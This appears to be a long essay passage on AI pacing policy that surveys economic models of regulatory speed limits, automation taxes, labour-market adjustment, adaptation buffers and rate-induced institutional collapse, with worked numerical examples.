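The technology is either good or bad. Society's payoff in each period, v, rises with the level if the technology is good and falls with it if the technology is bad. The developer's payoff is g(v), where g is increasing and convex and g(0) = 0, so the developer gives gains at least as much weight relative to losses as society does. The firm in the two-period example is one such developer, because it keeps all the gain and bears half the loss. Another is a firm that bears its full share of the losses but takes more than its share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo call such developers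 misaligned. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell what else the developer has learned or exactly how its interests differ from society's.

To set the limit, the regulator works out what path to choose if they controlled the technology directly and had only their own information:

maximise E[ Σ β^(t−1) · v(θ, ℓ_t) ], where ℓ_t ≥ ℓ_(t−1)

Here ℓ_t is the level in period t, θ is the technology's type (good or bad), and β is the discount factor. The cap in each period is the level the regulator would choose given what it has learned by then, so the cap is adaptive. Developers pay no tax below the cap and may not exceed it. In the two-period example, where waiting reveals whether the technology is good, the cap is zero in the first period. In the second, it rises to full adoption if the technology is good and stays at zero otherwise.

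The term "speed limit" is slightly misleading. The rule caps the level at each date, so a developer who has fallen behind may jump straight to the current cap.

### The best worst-case guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no policy gives society a better worst-case outcome than the adaptive cap. A policy's worst case occurs when the developer has the most harmful combination of preferences and private information that the model allows.

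The proof begins with a developer who knows only what the regulator knows. No policy can then do better than direct control by the regulator, so the value of direct control is the most that any policy can guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that under the cap, society's expected payoff never falls below this value. If the developer moves as fast as the cap allows, the outcome is the same as under direct control. It would move more slowly only because of bad news, the hope of learning more, or some similar reason. Since the developer is at least as keen on the technology as society is, any reason strong enough to slow it down would also justify the delay for society.

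In a single period of the earlier example, adoption is worthwhile for the firm if the probability that the technology is good is above 60%, and for society if it is above 75%. Suppose the regulator puts the probability at 80% and allows adoption, for an expected gain of 0.2. The firm then does some private research.

- If the research leaves the firm either 70% or 90% confident, with equal chances, it adopts either way. Society's expected gain is still 0.2.
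- If the research leaves the firm either 40% confident or completely certain, it adopts only when certain. Society's expected gain rises to about 0.67.

At 70% confidence the firm goes ahead, although society would stop if it had the same information. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" in their 2024 paper and show that it can make a simple tax on research perform very badly. In the worst case, each stretch without a disaster leaves the developer just confident enough to pay the tax and continue, and the eventual harm has no limit. They think this pattern is natural for rare and extreme harms, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology, because the absence of disaster keeps raising the developer's confidence. A cap limits how far the developer can proceed while weakly optimistic.

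### Whether the regulator would keep to the limit

A government may announce a policy and later prefer a different one. Developers who expect this may change their behavior now to influence the later rules. The government may also learn enough about a developer to see that some of the precautions it originally imposed are unnecessary. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other policy would do at least as well against every possible developer and better against some.

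Their second theorem, which assumes a finite number of technology levels, states that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee against every possible combination of private information and preferences. Other policies, such as the same cap with a subsidy for developers who reach it, can match that guarantee at the start. But once development was under way, the regulator would want to cancel the subsidy, because it encourages developers with bad news to continue, and only the cap would remain.

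This property is useful because governments often cannot bind themselves in advance. But the theorem applies to a regulator who keeps pursuing society's interests. A regulator who gives in to lobbying, or a new government with different aims, could still abandon the limit.

### Using the time to reduce harm

So far, the only benefit of waiting has been information. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider that people might use the time to make the technology safer, for example by passing laws, doing safety research or developing vaccines. In this version, a bad technology can become good, but the rate at which this happens may fall as the technology's level rises, because harm is harder to mitigate at larger scales. They state that both theorems still hold once the regulator recalculates the cap to account for this.

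In the two-period example, suppose that waiting reveals no new information but lets people fix half of all bad technologies. The probability that the technology is good rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and adopting it in the second period is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, still more than the 0.4 from adopting at once. If people could fix only a quarter of bad technologies, waiting would also be worth 0.4, and they would have no reason to prefer it. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how much safer waiting would make the technology, which the model does not supply.

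### Judgement, rivals and enforcement

The guarantee protects society against ignorance about the developer, but not against the regulator's own mistakes. In the two-period example, a regulator who puts the probability of a good technology at 80% should make the firm wait. At 90%, adopting at once is worth 1.2 and waiting only 0.9, so the regulator should let the firm go ahead. A regulator would find it very difficult to tell 80% from 90% for a technology that nobody has used yet.

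Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful models have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a great deal by building them. But if a danger appears only at higher levels of capability, several years without significant harm at lower levels are little evidence against it.

The model also has only one developer. *Robust Technology Regulation* allows for several firms, but as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, they do not compete. In a race, a firm with bad news may carry on because it expects a rival to do so anyway. A cap on every firm would still stop them all at the same level, but society could no longer rely on firms that discovered a danger to slow down before reaching the cap. Competition may make a large difference. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*,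 three racing companies get through the previous section's scenario of rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

The regulator must also be able to observe the level of technology, which the model represents as a single number. For AI, this could mean computing power, performance on tests or the number of users, and a cap on one doesn't necessarily limit the others. Companies may also have models that outsiders have never seen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that firms that have agreed to hold back have more reason to break the agreement when their internal capabilities stay hidden for longer, because they can build a bigger lead before rivals respond. The same delay would let a company exceed a regulator's cap unnoticed. Gan notes, in a comparison of rules for pacing, that a regulator who instead capped the monthly risk of catastrophe would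 need outside assessors to estimate that risk.

Finally, the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite in the model. Some possible developer would always be keen enough to pay a finite fine, so the worst-case guarantee would disappear. Real regulators would need something closer to the ability to stop the work, such as by cutting off access to computing power, than to a fine, which a wealthy company could pay and carry on working.

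### A ceiling without a floor

Koh and Sanguanmoo's result sets a maximum speed but no minimum. Moving more slowly than the cap allows never reduces the regulator's guarantee, so the regulator has no need to hurry developers. But this follows from the assumption that developers are always at least as keen on the technology as society is. Gans notes that economists who study innovation usually worry instead that firms develop and adopt new technologies too slowly.

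Suppose a company that makes an AI model for detecting cancer earns only a tenth of the benefit to patients but would have to pay for half of any harm. If the model is good with probability 0.9 and the gains and losses are as before, society expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 a period from its use. The company expects 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1.5 = −0.06, so it doesn't release the model. The theorems assume convexity, which rules out companies like this one, so they cannot show whether a minimum speed is also necessary.

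## Jobs and incomes when automation comes quickly

Automation can harm workers even when everyone knows its effects in advance, so there may be a case for slowing it even if nobody learns anything from the delay. In the earlier retraining example, speed made things worse only if harm grew more than proportionally with the number of people out of work at once. Economists have several reasons to think harm does grow this way.

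When automation is slow, job losses can happen largely through retirement. About 2% of American workers retire each year, the rate that Lehr and Restrepo (2024) use in *Optimal Gradualism*. If an occupation loses 30% of its jobs over thirty years, employers can make the cuts by not replacing some of the workers who retire. If it loses them over three years, retirements cover only about 6 of the 30 percentage points, and many of the other losses will be layoffs.

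Displaced workers also need money to live on while they retrain. Lehr and Restrepo cite median liquid wealth of $1,714 for American households in 2010, and people without a job find it hard to borrow. A worker who gets six months' warning instead of ten years' has little time to save and may have to take the first job available. People who lose similar jobs also tend to look for similar work, and if many of them do so at once, they push down wages for that work.

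### Crowding and giving up

The economist Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, comes close to running the independence test from the first section. He fixes the share of jobs that will eventually be automated, ī, and varies only the speed, κ. If a is the fraction of this automation already complete, then

da/dt = κ · a(1 − a)

and the number of people losing their jobs peaks at īκ/4 a year. Suppose ī is 30% of the workforce. With κ at 0.2, most of the change takes about 22 years, and at the peak 1.5% of the workforce loses its jobs each year. With κ at 1, it takes a little over four years and the peak is 7.5%.

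Displaced workers either retrain or give up and leave the labour force permanently. They are more likely to leave when people lose their jobs faster than others finish retraining, and when the remaining jobs pay little. Faster automation therefore causes more people to leave, even if the same number of jobs disappear. Those who stay may eventually earn more because they have fewer competitors, so a damaging transition could look successful if judged by average wages.

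The result depends on this assumption about giving up. In the simple version of the model, each person retrains at the same rate however many others are waiting. If the chance of giving up were also constant, the same number of people would leave the labour force however quickly automation came, and the total time unemployed would also be the same, as in the retraining example.

Levy Yeyati concludes that firms automate too quickly because they don't consider how their layoffs affect other workers' prospects. But he prefers better retraining to a permanent speed limit, since an economy that can retrain people faster can also automate faster without losing them. A follow-up, *Too Old to Adjust*, adds that older workers complete retraining less often and give up more readily, so rapid automation does more damage in an ageing workforce.

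### A temporary tax on automation

Lehr and Restrepo model the economy as a set of islands, each representing a kind of job. A new technology can do the work on some islands, and its cost falls over time. Wages there fall with it, because no firm will pay a worker more than the machine costs, while wages on the other islands rise. Workers leave the affected islands for others at a constant rate, which Lehr and Restrepo put at 2.7% a year for routine jobs in the United States. After ten years, about three-quarters of those who had not retired would still be on the affected islands.

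Everyone earns more in the long run, but workers who are slow to move lose income first. A 10% tax on the technology keeps wages on the affected islands 10% higher than they would otherwise be, while people find a way out. The best tax at any moment is

τ = Σ (Wᵢ / M) · (gᵢ − 1) · eᵢ

where Wᵢ is the total wages of group i and M is spending on the technology. The value to society of giving the group an extra dollar, relative to the average person, is gᵢ, and eᵢ is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1%.

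Suppose workers on an affected island earn $200 billion in total, and firms spend $100 billion on machines that do the same work. An extra dollar is worth 20% more to these workers than to the average person, and 1% more automation lowers their wages by 0.2%. Their wages are twice the spending on machines, so the island adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, to the tax. As workers leave the island, its total wages shrink, and the tax eventually falls to zero.

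Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to the automation of routine jobs after 1985 and to the growth of Chinese imports after 1991. The ranges in the table reflect different assumptions about whether workers can borrow and share risks.

| | Automation of routine jobs | Imports from China |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of affected workers, no tax | −1% to −3% | −10% to −12% |
| Welfare of other workers, no tax | +8% | +0.6% |
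| Best tax at the start | 7% to 16% | 6% to 15% |
| Gain to affected workers from the tax | 2 to 4 points | 1 to 3 points |
| Cost to other workers | 1 to 2 points | 0.01 to 0.05 points |
| Welfare effect if the technology itself advances half as fast | −0.42% | −0.05% |

If workers can save and borrow, the best policy holds back automation entirely for about five years. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing a technology and promising not to deploy it until later, so that people can save and start looking for other work. If taxing automation makes workers less inclined to change jobs, the government should phase the tax out sooner.

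The last row of the table shows that slower invention reduces welfare in both cases, even without a tax. A small tax prevents only the uses of a machine that barely save money, so little output is lost, and it raises revenue. Slower invention makes every machine more expensive and raises no revenue. With the best tax in place, faster invention is always beneficial in the model, because the government can slow adoption as much as it likes. The argument therefore supports slowing the adoption of AI but not slowing AI research.

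This conclusion assumes that the technology has no other dangers and that displaced workers can move to jobs where wages are rising. If AI could do most kinds of work, there might be few such jobs, and a temporary tax would only postpone workers' losses.

In *The Price of Intelligence* (2025), Lehr and Restrepo argue against an extra tax on AI because AI companies with few competitors already charge well above their costs. Businesses therefore use less AI, which protects some workers at consumers' expense. For each of 525 occupations, Lehr and Restrepo imagined an AI model that does the work at half the cost of a person. In every occupation, the gains from cheaper AI outweighed the concern about who loses. They allow a possible exception in the very short run, when disruption is greatest, and the case for restraining AI use is stronger where AI companies compete more. Restrepo sits on an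 economic advisory council at Anthropic, one of the companies whose pricing the paper concerns.

### When workers cannot borrow

Lehr and Restrepo's tax helps people who need money more than others do. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that a government should slow automation even if it doesn't want to redistribute income.

Suppose automation lowers a worker's income by $10,000 this year and raises it by $13,000 in five years. At an interest rate of 5%, the later gain is worth about $10,200 today, so a worker who could borrow at that rate would come out slightly ahead. For a worker who can borrow only on a credit card at 20%, the gain is worth about $5,200 today, which doesn't make up for the loss. Firms use something like the 5% rate when they decide how much to automate, but many displaced workers face the 20% rate. Firms therefore automate too early, when incomes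 are lowest and workers most need credit.

Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the best speed of automation is considerably lower than the one firms choose, and that slowing down raises welfare by 4%. Lehr and Restrepo get a negative result for slower technology. The results differ largely because Beraja and Zorzi use a tax to slow adoption without slowing invention.

### When new jobs stop appearing

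So far, rapid change has harmed the people it displaces. Aghion and Blanchard (1994), in *On the Speed of Transition in Central Europe*, describe how it could also stop the rest of the economy from creating jobs. After communism, state firms needed to restructure, which meant dismissing some workers and making the others more productive. New private firms had to employ the people they dismissed. Aghion and Blanchard assume that private job creation, H, depends on profit per worker:

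H = a(y − z − w)

Here y is what a worker produces, w is the wage, z is the tax on each job, and a measures how strongly firms respond to profit. Unemployment has two opposite effects on job creation, H. It lowers wages, which encourages hiring, but it also raises z, because the employed must pay for unemployment benefits. If the benefit is $1,000 a month, each employed person pays $111 a month when unemployment is 10%, $250 when it is 20%, and $667 when it is 40%. Job creation therefore rises with unemployment at first and then falls.

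The peak of this curve sets a maximum speed for restructuring. Suppose private firms can create jobs for at most 2% of the labour force each year, and each state firm dismisses half its workers when it restructures. If firms employing more than 4% of the labour force restructure each year, unemployment keeps rising, taxes rise with it, and private firms eventually close. This happens even if every restructured firm produces more than before.

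In the model, slowing down when already below the maximum speed doesn't make success more likely, but fear of failure can still cause failure. Investors who expect unemployment to get out of control will not create the jobs that would have prevented it. Aghion and Blanchard suggest that a government could announce that it will suspend restructuring if unemployment passes a certain level. If investors believe the promise, they keep investing, and the government may never have to act on it.

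Poland had some of the strain but not the collapse. Unemployment reached 15.7% at the end of 1993, and in 1992 only 2.3% of the unemployed found work each month, compared with 25% in the United States. High unemployment slowed restructuring without any decision by the government, because workers in state firms had an effective veto and used it. A later review, *Optimal Speed of Transition 10 Years After*, notes that people often left state jobs by choice, which makes it doubtful that governments controlled the pace at all.

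Jurajda and Terrell, in *What Drives the Speed of Job Reallocation During Episodes of Massive Adjustment?*, provide evidence against the stall. They compared the Czech Republic, which closed old jobs gradually, with Estonia, which closed them rapidly, and found that drastic job losses did little or nothing to slow the creation of new jobs. Estonia may have stayed below its maximum speed, but nobody has shown where that maximum lies. For AI, the danger would also depend on how governments pay for benefits. If they taxed AI companies' profits instead of jobs, higher unemployment would not make hiring more expensive.

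### Chinese imports and telephone operators

The best-known evidence that workers adjust slowly comes from David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and their colleagues, who studied the growth of American imports from China. They followed the earnings of people who worked in different industries in 1991. They used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand. Lehr and Restrepo report that the average worker in an exposed industry lost about half a year's pay between 1992 and 2007, relative to workers with no exposure. The two groups' earnings had followed similar paths before 1991.

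These losses show that adjustment can take more than a decade, but not how much a slower rise in imports would have helped. Slow adjustment also limits what a short delay can achieve. If 1.8% of affected workers move each year, as Lehr and Restrepo estimate, and another 2% retire, only about 17% will have left after five years and 32% after ten.

In a 2026 discussion of the China shock, the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, puts the most exposed 5% of the workforce at about six million people in 1991. Most workers had no exposure. In *AI versus the China Shock*, the group argues that the differences between the two shocks should ease fears of mass disruption from AI. But AI can affect many more occupations than Chinese imports did, and if it displaces workers in many of them at once, those workers will have fewer unaffected jobs to move to.

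In an older case, the effects of automation on people who already had the job can be distinguished from the effects on those who would have taken it later. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the American telephone network, replacing operators, who held one of the most common jobs for women. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that made the change at different times and linked census records to follow individual operators.

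Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as before, because clerical and service work grew. But ten years later, the existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. This fits the idea that new entrants can move into other work more easily than experienced workers can, so spreading a change over a generation might help. However, the study compares cities that had automated with cities that had not, so it doesn't measure the effect of automating faster.

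### AI and young workers

AI seems to have affected young workers first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. The November 2025 version reported a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. In the August 2026 revision, with data up to June, the gap was 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses.

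The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present it as a measure of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they control for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in government survey data and did not find it. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The two findings are compatible if young people who can't get jobs in exposed occupations are finding other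 work, perhaps on worse terms.

French data also show a difference in hiring. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022, permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment was no different at firms using AI intensively than at other firms. In the United States, a November report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) counted 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. Its researchers warned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

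If AI is responsible, firms are so far adjusting by hiring less, which is easiest on existing staff. This works only while jobs disappear no faster than people leave. If 10% of a firm's staff leave each year, it can cut 10% of its jobs by not replacing them, but if AI takes over 25% of its jobs in a year, it must dismiss people or keep paying staff it no longer needs. The present data can't show what happens when jobs disappear faster than people leave, and slow adoption may keep many firms from reaching that point.

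### Compensation instead of delay

If the government could compensate everyone who lost out, it would not need to slow automation for their sake. Suppose automating a job adds $30,000 a year to the income of everyone else and costs the worker $20,000. The government could tax away $20,000 of the gain and give it to the worker, leaving nobody worse off and others $10,000 better off. Delay would also protect the worker, but would forgo that $10,000. Similarly, in Lehr and Restrepo's model, the best tax on the technology is zero if payments can go specifically to the affected workers.

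Governments have found it very difficult to compensate displaced workers. The United States has a programme for workers displaced by trade, which offers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings lost to trade, according to an estimate by Autor and colleagues that Lehr and Restrepo cite. Even counting all government transfers, the increase was about ten cents. Officials must decide who lost a job because of trade and who would have lost it anyway, which is expensive and often subjective. AI could make this harder if it mainly affects hiring, because graduates who were never hired have no lost job to show as evidence.

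Universal programmes don't require anyone to identify the losers, but they also pay people who lost nothing and can weaken the incentive to work. Lehr and Restrepo find that such programmes are a poor substitute for an automation tax when only a small group needs help. This objection is weaker if AI displaces a large share of the workforce, because less of the money would go to people who don't need it. Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation brings important gains even when social insurance is generous.

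A government can also use one tax both to limit automation and to support displaced workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that lose customers when laid-off workers spend less. If ten similar firms share the loss, each bears only a tenth of the loss its own layoffs cause, so it automates too much. A tax on each automated task can make the firm pay for the other nine-tenths. Giving the revenue to displaced workers doesn't weaken the tax's effect on automation, because the firm pays the same amount wherever the money goes.

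Money may not replace everything that people lose with a job. According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. This policy could work without slowing AI, but only if new jobs appeared about as quickly as the old ones disappeared.

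Compensation also has to keep up with the technology. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a tax on workers whose wages AI raises, with the revenue going to those whose wages it lowers. Because total output grows, there is always a tax rate that keeps the losers at their original wage and still leaves the winners better off. But the necessary rate changes as AI improves, and in some cases it rises throughout the transition. It also depends on how many people lose. If each loser needs $10,000 a year and there are four winners for every loser, each winner pays $2,500, but if there is only one winner for every loser, each pays $10,000. If AI made most of the change in three years and the legislature took five to raise the tax, many people would go without full compensation.

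## How fast institutions can adapt

Tax law may change too slowly, and so may hospitals, police forces, schools and regulators. When AI makes something new possible, they may all have to change how they work before the new capability does serious harm. If they can adapt only so quickly, there is a limit to the speed of change they can withstand.

### From a capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five steps. A developer creates the capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use leads to an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Most policy on advanced AI targets the first two steps, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Adaptation means reducing the expected damage without changing those two steps.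 People can make harmful use more difficult or costly (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the consequences when it succeeds (remedy).

In one example, a criminal wants to steal designs from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign state, and uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are deceptive messages aimed at particular employees. The company can avoid some of these emails by hiding its employees' contact details. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise the emails and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones to make the stolen files less useful to the buyer.

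The effects of these measures multiply. If AI lets the criminal send ten times as many emails, the company is no worse off as long as avoidance halves the number that arrive, defence cuts their success rate by 60% and remedy halves the damage from each theft, because 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. But the company might take down a staff directory in an afternoon and need a year to change who can open which files, and until then it faces the new threat with some of its old defences.

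Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt by repeatedly assessing risks, comparing possible responses, carrying out the best ones and measuring whether they work. Governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm, so knowing about a danger is not enough. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than society can carry out solutions, and that some of the damage may be irreversible if nobody acts early.

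A regulator that can complete this cycle for four new risks a year will keep up if three appear each year. If six appear each year, it will have ten unaddressed risks after five years and twenty after ten. Faster progress therefore does little harm of this kind until more than four risks appear each year, when each additional one adds to the backlog. Slowing progress until only four appear each year would stop the backlog from growing but would not reduce it.

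### The time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During that period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can prepare.

The buffer exists because new capabilities are expensive at first, and it ends because they quickly become cheap. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If C₀ is the initial cost, C₁ is the cost that a dangerous group can afford, and d is the number of tenfold falls in cost per year, then

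length of the buffer = log₁₀(C₀ / C₁) / d

If the cost fell tenfold every two years, it would go from $4.6 million to $4,600 in six years. At a tenfold fall every year, it would take three years. If hospitals need four years to secure their computers, they would finish before the cost reached $4,600 in the first case but not in the second.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide availability, for example by keeping their newest models private for months or years. Researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner thinks it was already clear that AI would help novices create known pathogens, so governments should have been working on measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and building capacity to produce vaccines quickly.

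Estimates of the buffer's length have fallen. Toner describes a gap of months or years between private models and openly available equivalents. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A few months might be enough to fix a known flaw in a web browser, but not to replace the old equipment in every hospital. For defences that take this long, early forecasts are likely to help more than a short delay in release.

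Toner also warns that the buffers may not be enough if AI advances very quickly. Several threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, and the same officials would have to deal with all of them. A buffer can also end without warning if someone finds a technique that makes already publicly available models much better at hacking.

### Why law lags

David Collingridge described a more general difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know the effects, they depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

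Faster adoption can make the dilemma worse. Suppose the effects of AI tutors on children's education take six years to become clear, however quickly schools adopt them, because children take just as long to grow up. If schools take ten years to become dependent on the tutors, the government has four years in which it knows the effects and can still change course easily. If schools become dependent in three years, they will have relied on the tutors for another three before anyone knows the effects.

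Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to advance faster than the law. (In other contexts, "pacing" means deliberately controlling AI progress.) Legislatures have time for only a few major bills a year, and agencies have to gather evidence, consult the public and defend their rules in court. The technology may have changed by the time a rule takes effect. For example, a law might apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. If the law took three years to pass, developers could by then match a model at the threshold with about one twenty-seventh of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model.

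Governments can act faster when they already have the powers they need, but the result may be crude. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments favour this kind of measure because the executive can restrict a few companies by itself, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. When change is rapid, governments may therefore still make rules, but blunt ones.

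### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, which compresses the century after 1925 into ten years, also shows how little time there would be to build institutions. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The United States drops an atomic bomb three months after starting the project to build one. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year, and governments found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO in less than eight months.

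Robert F. Kennedy, who was involved in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one man's judgement about a crisis that ended well.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such rapid progress would create distinctive problems that people should prepare for, not that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. An obvious reply is that superintelligent AI, if it does what people intend, could solve these problems better than anyone can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster.

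Other preparations can't wait for superintelligence to help. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a government, and it would then also control the superintelligence that was supposed to help. Treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, even with excellent advice. Political terms also last for years, so voters may choose the people who will govern the transition well before it starts. Precedents can last even longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had barely changed in nearly 60 years.

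Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. They could therefore promise that whichever of them developed superintelligence first would share the benefits. Once one country had developed it, that country would have no reason to make the promise.

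Institutions can often gain as much time by starting early as by slowing the technology down. If a treaty takes four years to negotiate and would otherwise be two years late, diplomats can finish in time by starting two years sooner, which is usually easier than delaying the technology by two years. But they can start early only if they know what the treaty should cover. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's challenges. When nobody foresees a problem, people can rely only on general resilience and whatever time the transition allows.

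### Rate-induced transitions

Faster change leaves institutions less time to adapt and leads to more mistakes, but it could also cause a collapse that slower change would have avoided. Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues describe how this can happen in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023). In models of coral reefs, one of their examples, corals that tolerate more heat have time to evolve and spread if the sea warms slowly, but reefs decline if it warms quickly.

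Many tipping points depend on the level of some condition. A reef, for example, can't survive above a certain temperature, however slowly the sea warms. A random shock can also push a system out of a stable state. In a rate-induced transition, a stable state exists at every level of the condition, but it moves as the condition changes, and the system fails because it can't follow quickly enough.

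A short equation shows how this could apply to institutions. Let g be the gap between the level of technology and the level that institutions can handle. Technology advances at speed s, and institutions try to catch up:

dg/dt = s − k · g · (1 − g/G)

Here k measures how strongly institutions respond to a gap, and G is the gap at which they stop coping. A larger gap prompts more reform at first, but as it approaches G, emergencies take up the time that officials would have spent on reform. Beyond G, institutions fall further behind even if technology stops advancing. They catch up fastest when the gap is half of G, at a rate of kG/4, which is the critical rate. If technology keeps advancing faster than this, the gap never stops growing.

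With purely illustrative values of k = 0.4 a year and G = 10, the critical rate is 1 unit a year. The table shows what happens when technology advances by 20 units at different speeds and then stops.

| Speed (units a year) | Time taken | Gap at the end | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 years | 1.5 | Institutions catch up |
| 1.1 | 18 years | 4.8 | Institutions catch up |
| 2 | 10 years | 18 | Institutions never catch up |

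Every row ends with the same technology, so the example passes the independence test from the first section. It also shows that a society can exceed the critical rate for a while and survive. At 1.1 units a year, the gap would eventually become fatal, but the advance ends before that happens. For an advance of 20 units, institutions survive any speed up to about 1.5 units a year.

The collapse depends on the assumption that a large gap makes institutions less able to respond. If institutions always caught up at a rate proportional to the gap, the gap would settle at s/k, where s is the speed of the transition and k is the constant of proportionality. Doubling the speed would then double the gap, but no speed would cause a collapse.

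For societies, this is still largely an analogy. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest disruptive technologies, Brexit and financial crashes as social examples, but nobody has measured k or G for a country, and it is hard to show that a crash came from the speed of a change rather than its size. They note that researchers have never explicitly tested the idea even in forests. A legislature, unlike a reef, can also raise k by hiring more inspectors. The equation shows how an upper limit on speed could arise but doesn't give an estimate of it.

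The model also covers networks whose members help each other adapt. Members with few connections fail first, and well-connected members fail later as they lose the help they relied on. If institutions behave similarly, a national health agency might seem to cope well with rapid change until the small clinics that report new problems to it can no longer do so.

### Cooperation under rapid change

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim proposed that technological progress may make societies so complex and interdependent that they become fragile, and that this fragility could cause a catastrophe without any single dangerous invention. Such societies depend partly on cooperation, and a standard model from game theory shows how rapid change could weaken it.

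Suppose two AI companies agree to share information about safety failures. Each gains 3 a year while both keep the agreement. A company that breaks it gains 5 in the first year but only 1 a year after that, because its rival stops sharing too. If the agreement has an 80% chance of still being relevant each following year, keeping it is worth 15 on average and breaking it is worth 9. If new technology cuts that chance to 40%, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7. Breaking the agreement is worth more whenever the chance is below 50%.

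A faster pace damages cooperation if it makes agreements obsolete sooner than companies can renew them. If companies could renegotiate as quickly as the technology changed, they would still expect to deal with each other in future, so they would still have a reason to behave well.

### Slow adoption as a brake

Rate-induced transitions need a change from outside the system. Much of AI's effect on society comes from inside it, because companies and public bodies decide when to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor build on this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may transform society as electricity did, but expect this to take decades, because developers have to turn new methods into products and organisations have to adopt those products. They describe "speed limits" at each stage.

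In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan adds a final, slower stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. Factory owners first tried replacing steam power with electricity and changing nothing else, which did not work well. It took them 40 years to work out that, because electricity could supply power wherever it was needed, they could arrange the factory around an assembly line and train workers accordingly.

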